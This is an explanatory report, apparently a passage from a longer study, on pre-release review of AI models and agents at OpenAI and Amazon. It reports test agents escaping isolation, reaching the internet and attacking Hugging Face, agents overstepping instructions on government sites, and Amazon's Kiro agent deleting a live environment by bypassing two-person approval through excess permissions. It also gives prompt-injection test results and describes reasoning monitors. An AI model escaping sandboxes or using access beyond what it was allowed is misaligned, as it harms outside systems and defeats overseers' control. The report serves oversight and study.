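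OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk. A model that misbehaves during research should be contained, but once staff start using it, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before staff get access, testers check whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, and they replay records of past work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. They also check how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to catch.

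Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and has an automated system attack the model. Staff review the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use, and outside testers examine the most capable models. The company then publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Staff use is a form of staged release, and it can reveal problems that no one thought to test for. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. But OpenAI's employees are unusual users because they know the technology well and mostly want it to work. In two months of staff use, an invoice agent might receive few of the fraud attempts it would face in its first week at a small business.

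The stage reviews are also very new. OpenAI published its account of them on November 18, 2026, so outsiders have had little chance to see whether the review before staff use ever stops a model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A team that writes one has to explain why the risk is acceptable, not just answer the questions on a form.

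Suppose the invoice team claims that a fraudster can't steal more than $1,000 from a customer before somebody notices. It supports this with three smaller claims: the payment system rejects anything above $1,000, the agent can pay only approved suppliers, and a bookkeeper reads a list of payments every morning. It gives evidence for each, such as a test of the cap. A reviewer reading this argument may ask what stops a fraudster on the supplier list from sending fifty $1,000 invoices in one night. Nothing does, so the main claim is false even though the three smaller claims are true. If the team had instead answered forty separate questions, every answer could have been correct without anyone noticing this gap.

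OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaved.

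The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that it is still working on a framework to codify the practice. It also doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Nobody has data on a newly trained model comparable to the decades of data that aircraft engineers have on metal fatigue.

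These guidelines concern training, so they would not by themselves govern an agent's release. The closest equivalent for releases is a requirement in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording these conditions is valuable because it would give later reviewers a fixed standard for judging the invoice agent's rising rate of payments to unknown accounts.

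Safety cases can also become a formality. The product team usually writes the argument, knows what conclusion it needs, and can make a weak case read well. Rae and Alexander's warning about false reassurance may apply even more to safety cases than to forms, because a well-written argument is more persuasive than a list of answers. A safety case is most useful when someone outside the team has the time and authority to challenge it.

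### An early example: ChatGPT agent in July 2025

OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT agent more than a year before the stage reviews and has since released far more capable models. The review is still useful because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes both the test scores and the limits the company put on the product.

ChatGPT agent could browse websites, run code and read a user's files and email through connections to other services. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical risk, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This classification activated the safeguards the Preparedness Framework requires.

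The review also covered three ordinary risks. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page (prompt injection), the agent could make a mistake such as buying the wrong product, and a user could ask it to do something harmful. OpenAI thought prompt injection might do more damage than in earlier products because this agent had more tools at once. It compared the agent with two versions of Operator, its earlier browsing agent.

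| Test of the model's behaviour | ChatGPT agent | Operator (4o version) | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a web page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Resisted attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch and hand over data | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |

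The new agent was the best of the three at ignoring stray instructions but worse than the o3 version of Operator on the other tests. In the third test, one attack in three succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have about a 70% chance of getting the data. The tests covered the model alone, without the filters and other protections around it, so attacks on the full product presumably succeeded less often. OpenAI did not give a comparable figure for the full product.

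OpenAI's staff and several outside cybersecurity organisations also attacked the agent with prompt injections, looking for ways to steal data. The company used this work to develop the protections, and it built the visual-browser test in the table's first row from scenarios found through red teaming. It did not publish the specific attacks or the fixes that followed, to avoid helping future attackers. That is a fair reason, but without those details readers can't tell whether the testers found anything that OpenAI left unfixed.

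The limits on the product are easier to see:

- The agent had to ask the user before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.
- On sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, it stopped working if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI called this Watch Mode.
- When it ran code, the agent could download only images and certain data from the internet.
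- OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker could not use it to extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user.

The company also trained the agent to refuse transfers between financial accounts, a task close to the invoice agent's purpose. As the table shows, it refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time. The confirmation step was a second barrier. In tests, the agent asked the user for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of all actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate.

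Some of the evidence was weak. The agent passed all eight tests of whether it would reveal private data by mistake, but an agent that fails a quarter of such tests would still pass eight in a row about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). A perfect score for asking permission also does not show that users read the question before they click.

Watch Mode is weak evidence that the review was substantive, because Operator already had it. Switching off memory is better evidence, because product teams rarely remove a feature customers like without a reason. The restriction on the agent's code is similar evidence. OpenAI noted that it might revisit all three measures later. Loosening a limit can be sensible once better protections exist, but each change is a new decision about permissions that a reviewer should see.

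### How other companies' procedures compare

Microsoft's procedure starts from what people will use a product for, while OpenAI's starts from what a model can do.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers closer review | A plausible chance that a model or agent reaches a High or Critical threshold, and now each move from research to staff use to release | A foreseeable use or misuse that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights |
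| Who reviews | The Safety Advisory Group, using reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | The Sensitive Uses team, with a red team for products such as Copilot Cowork |
| Who is above the reviewers | The chief executive or a designated person decides, and the board can reverse the decision | A council of senior executives meets quarterly on responsible AI, and programme staff brief a board committee |
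| What the company publishes | Its frameworks, and a system card with test results for major releases | A yearly report with the number of reviews, and accounts of some products |

An agent that screens job applicants could not kill thousands of people, so it would not trigger OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it could easily affect someone's life opportunities and so would go to Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team. A model exceptionally good at finding security flaws would trigger OpenAI's framework whatever customers planned to do with it. A company that builds both models and products needs some reviews triggered by a model's capabilities and others triggered by its intended use.

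Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It revises the policy often, and new versions took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it could also gradually weaken the standard. Anthropic publishes each of these versions with a marked-up copy showing the changes, so outsiders can check for this. It also publishes a policy on reporting breaches and protecting the people who report them.

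Google has a similar framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share features such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and oversight from inside and outside the company. METR rightly describes several of these as "intentions", because promised oversight can range from a board that reads every dissent to one that receives a brief update twice a year.

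### Deadlines, staffing and changed launches

OpenAI's two frameworks contain several deadlines. For example, the company must publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days and consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. But neither framework gives SAG a minimum time to read the reports before a launch or a maximum time to answer. A maximum would protect product teams from long waits when reviewers are nearly at capacity, and a minimum would protect SAG's reading time, since SAG cannot make leadership wait.

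Neither framework gives the number of reviewers. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Publishing how many people work on these assessments, and how many launches they handle, would give readers some way to judge the dispute. Since November, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have also been assessing OpenAI's work (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

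The most useful unpublished figure is how often a review changed a launch. Individual cases become public, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' comments on one. But a company is more likely to publicise a pause that makes it look careful than a recommendation it rejected, so the few known cases are weak evidence of the usual result. OpenAI already records SAG's decisions and the reasons for them. Each year it could publish how many releases SAG examined, how many it asked to change, and how many times leadership went ahead against its advice. These counts would not reveal anything an attacker could use.

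## What happened when review met pressure to release at OpenAI?

OpenAI's published rules set out who may stop a model, but they don't show what people do when a launch date is close. Former OpenAI executives and directors have described its reviews under oath, which makes the company a good case for studying this. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

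Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a press statement, but the lawyers chose the questions, and Musk's side wanted the jury to hear about safety lapses. Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that several witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors decided Musk's claims about the charity, so their verdict doesn't settle who told the truth about the review of any one model.

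### The India test

During the earliest disputes, in 2022 and 2023, OpenAI reviewed new models through the Deployment Safety Board, a committee it ran jointly with Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models. The committee was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

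Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, spoke publicly in 2024 about what seems to be the same test. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

If the test went ahead as described, one of the two companies that had set up the committee bypassed it, and the committee could not review a release it didn't know about. This would be a clear case of policy–practice decoupling. Software that blocked the release of any model without a recorded approval would probably have done more good than a stricter policy.

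*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also describes a dispute about GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The committee may have been doing its job well by withholding approval from the other two, but the directors, who were supposed to check that the review system worked, had wrong information about its decisions.

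Toner has also complained that the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). That is less serious, since directors rarely consider individual launches, but it suggests that they could check little for themselves.

### A disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

A later argument, which press accounts sometimes confuse with the India test, was over whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's.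 To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

Murati was almost certainly talking about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman of falsely telling people that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo also contended that Altman released it without a review, which contradicts Murati's account. Hers is more credible because she was describing her own actions, and a lawyer's contention is not evidence.

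Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Molo's version of events was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depends on the assumption Molo gave him. Still, he has a point, because directors cannot test a model themselves, and a false statement about whether someone else has tested it removes their only check.

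In his own testimony, Altman described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Murati's evidence also calls for caution, because she now runs a rival company and had wider complaints about Altman. She accused him of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she also criticised the directors for firing him, which makes her less likely to have shaped her evidence to suit Musk. Altman may have misunderstood what his lawyers had told him. No recording or memo that would rule this out appears in the press accounts of her evidence.

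By Murati's account, the committee reviewed the model, so Altman did not overrule the committee. There is no public record of whether the committee then changed anything, so outsiders can't call the review substantive. The review happened only because one senior executive was suspicious enough to ask a lawyer. A product manager at the invoice company who heard that "legal says this version is exempt" might not have asked, or might not have had the rank to get an answer. A firm can remove the need for suspicion by treating an exemption as invalid until the person who granted it has signed it.

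The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Natasha McCauley, one of those who voted for it, testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Executives and employees did not support the decision, and Altman soon returned. McCauley then resigned. Dismissing the chief executive is formally a board's strongest power, but these directors could not keep him out. Smaller powers that they could use often, such as delaying a single model, would have served them better.

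### One week for GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could respond to speech and images, after squeezing the model's testing for catastrophic risks into about a week. Employees told The Washington Post that summer that they had felt pressure to finish in time for the launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

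In the month of the launch, OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group was already making recommendations before release. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited this statement in a letter to Altman. Even if it was true of GPT-4o, the public could learn very little from it. If the tests took, for example, five of the seven days, the group would have had two days to read the results, ask questions and write its recommendation, and almost no time to repeat a test that gave a strange result.

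A week isn't necessarily too short for a review, since automated tests can run overnight and the surgical checklist takes minutes. It matters more whether a bad result on the sixth day would have delayed the launch. If not, the review was a formality, even though the people running it worked extremely hard. The employees' complaints suggest it wouldn't have, but OpenAI found nothing that forced it to choose between delaying and launching, so no one can be sure. Ordinary launch pressure is easier to see here than in any other episode at OpenAI, and it didn't require anyone to lie or break a rule.

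### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that review could delay a release. Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. He told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that on many other occasions its questions and requests for more data before a final review had also led to delays. He said that nobody had pushed back.

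Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a major loss for the public, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. That assessment is more persuasive coming from a critic of the company. The requests burdened OpenAI, and the informal ones may matter most. A director who asks for a missing test result before finishing his review can delay a launch for days without a confrontation.

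However, Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know when or why it made the two requests. A delay lowers risk only if somebody uses the time. The review was probably substantive if the committee was waiting for the results of an unfinished test, but the committee merely postponed the release if the model came out three weeks later unchanged and with no new evidence. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, since management may have respected the committee, or the committee may never have asked for anything difficult.

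Even so, the committee repeatedly delayed models, so its powers were probably more than ceremonial. On this evidence, OpenAI's review was sometimes effective at the last stage before release. The failure that followed began in testing, long before any launch was up for approval.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a test of the models' skill at cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code and got into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

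OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and Not For Private Gain set out the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team notices agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission | The team does not grasp the significance, and testing goes on |
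| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the agents | Staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| July 4 | The agents crash an internal server | OpenAI patches the server and resumes cyber tests on July 7 |
| July | The agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI takes about a week to realise that its models are responsible, and does so only after Hugging Face reports the attack |

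OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and published a technical report in August. The company wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also said that the models had been trying to complete the tests it had given them. That is a fair point about the models' aims, but it is also why the incident matters for internal review. An agent assigned to pay invoices could do serious damage while trying to pay them.

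The security tool worked and people investigated the alert, but they made the wrong decision on June 27, so "ceremonial" does not describe that decision very well. The nearest parallel is NASA's treatment of the damaged O-rings, since one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

The staff on call also seem to have assumed that testing should continue unless someone could show a reason to stop. A few weeks later, OpenAI took the opposite approach to Astra's cyber abilities, assuming the worst because it could not rule it out. Under that rule, an agent's unexplained contact with the internet would have been enough to stop the test in June.

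OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they did not run on these tests. It is not known whether Kolter's committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The committee reviews releases, and nobody was proposing to release the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

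In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

### The August pause

On August 18, OpenAI said that it would slow its model training, adopt new safeguards and update the Preparedness Framework. It cited the Hugging Face incident and its preliminary finding that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It also delayed Astra's release. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. News reports differ slightly on the dates, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the first halt in July.

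The review was effective, since a finding about a model's abilities delayed the company's most important product while it was competing hard with Anthropic and preparing to go public. But the finding came a few weeks after an embarrassing incident, when state attorneys general were asking questions, so it is impossible to know whether the same test results would otherwise have stopped work.

Not For Private Gain objects instead that OpenAI had not set out safeguards for Critical models when it classified Astra, although its framework said it would do so before any model reached that level. The group accepts that OpenAI recognised the problem and promised an update, but argues that a framework which changes only after an incident has failed at its purpose. That seems too harsh, because the framework did require OpenAI to stop, which is its most important function. However, it did not specify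 when OpenAI could safely start again, and a company under pressure to release will find that question harder to answer honestly.

### Splitting up the Preparedness team

OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Financial Times. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, and its members changed jobs. OpenAI disputes that the team was disbanded. It says that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

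TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody disputes OpenAI's new arrangement, in which senior people inside existing teams each handle one kind of risk. Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

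His argument has some merit. The laboratory specialists Huising studied gained influence by working closely with the scientists they supervised, and a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. A cyber expert who sat with the engineers would have been well placed to explain in May why the agents' behaviour was alarming.

The main argument against placing risk experts inside product or research teams is that they share the team's deadlines and often its bonus, which can compromise their independence. TNW adds that no single team now sees all the risks together, and that OpenAI has not publicly named the people who make each call. OpenAI has also dissolved risk teams before. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for the risks of much more capable AI, testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the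 team. It also broke up a group working on how to keep such AI under human control. Staff could apply for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, and she left. With each such change, reviewers lose the relationships that the workers in Ali and colleagues' study depended on.

The August pause came after the team's break-up, so the evidence does not support calling the break-up an attack on review. But the pause may have depended heavily on work the team had already done, and its former members will not always be at the company. A good test, which TNW suggests, is whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers the need for it.

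### The September pause

The next pause came within weeks, after an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot service on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the fix by attacking the system again. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed in offline environments on October 1, after 11 days.

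IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the safety case. Because the company had written these assumptions down, one agent's visit to a chatbot was enough to pause training and evaluation of its top models, even though the visit apparently did little harm. Far more alarming behaviour in June had not stopped any tests.

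The review was effective, but it was examining a problem that the review process had failed to prevent. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run only 23 days earlier, after promising stronger safeguards. Either nobody tested the internet restrictions hard enough in August, or the testers missed the gap.

By TNW's test, OpenAI did fairly well, since it announced the pause itself. A few hours earlier, it had also disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. But Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, separately reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report. According to Condon, OpenAI said it expected to have to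 "hit pause" again.

### Two resignations

Two employees of the leading AI companies resigned that autumn and said publicly that this way of working was dangerous. One of them, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". His criticism extends to Anthropic, which many people regard as more careful than OpenAI. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during testing, so he was not relying only on OpenAI's record. By then the chief executives of both companies had called for the industry to slow down, which concedes part of his case, though both went on building more capable models. Because Coxon was criticising the whole enterprise, his claim cannot be checked against what happened to one model, as the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo can.

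David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, a day after news that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He was therefore well placed to see how the written procedure worked in practice. He told NPR that the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, and he did not ask for a better procedure.

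Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's main argument against iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

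OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He said the company was making its testing environments more secure, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The two pauses support his claim, but they also support Robinson's, since both followed failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, argued for iterative deployment. Its example was the long-running model whose failures during staff use had become new tests. Planning alone seems unlikely to have found problems that nobody had thought of.

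Whether Robinson is right depends on how fast a company learns compared with how fast its models change. Suppose each launch carries a 5% chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and over enough launches it approaches certainty, as he says. But if the company learned enough from each launch to halve the risk of the next, the chance of ever having a serious failure would stay below 10%. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crash investigations.

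Aircraft designs change slowly, however, so a lesson from one crash stays useful for decades. Each new AI model can do things the last one could not, so some old lessons will not apply. Fewer failures would not be enough either if each one did ten times as much harm. Learning from small failures also depends on noticing them, and OpenAI did not act in time on two months of warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Checking afterwards is expensive too. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, searching its records for other things its agents did without permission.

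Robinson hired a public relations firm, and some readers asked how much OpenAI stock people like him had sold before they spoke out. His interests deserve some scrutiny, but they have little bearing on his argument, which anyone can check against OpenAI's published record. A better objection is that he worked on the reports for 12 launches and might have pressed for changes from inside. He accepted that perhaps he should have stayed and fought, but wrote that he and his colleagues were sprinting so hard that they seldom had time to consider big changes. If so, they had the same problem as the reviewer with 99 products in her queue, and for much the same reason.

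He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company. In the week his essay appeared, AI executives met President Trump and signed a nonbinding pledge to add safety controls.

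## What did Amazon's outages show about sign-off on agents' work?

OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether a model was ready for use. Amazon's engineers were already using an agent to change systems that customers depend on, and somebody had to check those changes.

The agent, Kiro, writes and edits software. Amazon launched it in July 2025 and also sells it by subscription. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and closely tracked how many employees used it.

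### Thirteen hours in December

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost use of one system for 13 hours. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes the *Financial Times* report that broke the story the following February. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

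Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. An engineer's role (a set of account permissions) allowed more than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and called the event "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The *Financial Times* had also quoted a senior employee as saying that AI tools had caused two recent outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim of a second event at AWS was entirely false.

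Amazon did not deny that the engineer had been using Kiro, so the two sides mostly disagree about which cause to blame. With a narrower role, the agent could not have deleted the environment. But an engineer with the same broad role probably would not have deleted a live system to fix it. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, said in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that people act with some understanding of what they should leave alone, while an AI system uses whatever it can reach to achieve its goal.

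In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described this behaviour in an interview with The Register. He spoke of agents that are told to upgrade a database and become fixated on deleting and recreating it, although nobody has attacked them. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) summarises the interview. Brandwine was not talking about the December event, but his example makes it harder to accept that any developer tool would have carried the same risk.

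The evidence on both sides is limited. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon, which spoke on the record, sells the product in question. A full post-mortem would help, but AWS publishes only about one a year, by The Stack's count. Amazon is right that the event was small. An AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

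### How the agent avoided the two-person rule

Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it goes live, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In December it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and someone had mistakenly given that engineer more access than expected, so the usual approval did not stop the change.

A two-person rule is reliable only if the software enforces it. Suppose the invoice agent's customer requires two people to approve any payment above $5,000, but the bookkeeper still has an administrator's account from when she was the only employee, and it can pay any amount. For years this does no harm, because she always asks her manager first. Then the agent starts working through her account. It doesn't ask the manager, so it pays the first large fraudulent invoice without a second approval.

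This is policy–practice decoupling. A launch review of the Kiro agent alone would have missed it, because the fault was in a user's account.

After the event, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This addresses the right problem, since it limits what an engineer's agent can reach. But as The Stack pointed out, Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the engineer gives the agent a task days later, the colleague has approved the agent's actions without knowing what they would be.

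Giving agents separate accounts would do more. Brandwine said that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so that the logs record that an agent acted on an engineer's behalf, not that the engineer acted. A reviewer can then give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has, and an investigator can see which of them acted. Hembree does not say when Amazon started this, so it may not have been a response to the December event.

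### The March outages and the deleted line

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the *Financial Times*. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. According to Fortune (2026), more than 22,000 people reported a problem to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

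Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend the March 10 weekly operations meeting, which is normally optional. The briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times*, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many customers or systems. Its list of contributing factors included AI-assisted changes and new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

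Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the document. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that line before the meeting. Tech Brew attributes a similar finding to CNBC, which also obtained internal documents.

Amazon responded on March 11 that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon said the real cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than they should have. The company had since updated its guidance. It described the meeting as routine and said the *Financial Times* had corrected some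 of its initial claims.

It is odd to call the cause unrelated to AI when a tool's bad advice led to the engineer's mistake. Still, Amazon has a point about how far the mistake spread, because engineers will always make some mistakes, with or without AI, and a well-built system contains them.

The deleted line and Amazon's denial could both be accurate, because they cover different periods. The line concerned several months of incidents, while Amazon's reply covered only outages within about a week. The deletion doesn't prove whether the line was true, since somebody may have removed it to protect the company's AI plans, or because they checked the incidents and found it was wrong. If the line was right, though, engineers met to discuss the outages without a document that named one of the causes.

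Neither side has published how often AI-assisted changes cause incidents compared with other changes, which is the figure that would help most. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". If AI were exactly as reliable as people and assisted with half of Amazon's changes, it would still be a factor in about half of the incidents.

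### A rule that Amazon says it never made

In the same briefing note, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, according to a *Financial Times* story that Ars Technica also ran as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

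The evidence for the rule is therefore a document that reporters have seen but the public has not, and Amazon flatly denies the rule. Treadwell may have announced something that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have mistaken a proposal for a decision. Many commentators ignored the denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, told business leaders that Amazon had introduced the reviews and advised them to require senior approval on their own critical systems.

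Amazon does seem to have tightened approval in another way. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary reset covering roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". If the reset applied to every change on those systems, whether or not AI had helped, Amazon could truthfully deny making a new rule for engineers who use AI.

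The 90 days would have ended around June 2026, but there seems to be no public account of how the reset ended or whether any sign-off rule survived it. Amazon's public statements have since moved away from having people approve each action. In the June interview, Brandwine said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms, and he used Vaughan's term, the normalisation of deviance. Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, and to add automatic limits, narrow permissions and complete logs.

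Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because customers will buy far more agents if nobody has to approve each step. The argument may still be right, since a bookkeeper who clicks through sixty payments a morning has the problem that Brandwine describes. But holding an engineer responsible after an outage does not prevent it, and she may not know that she has more access than she needs, as in December.

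### What Amazon measured

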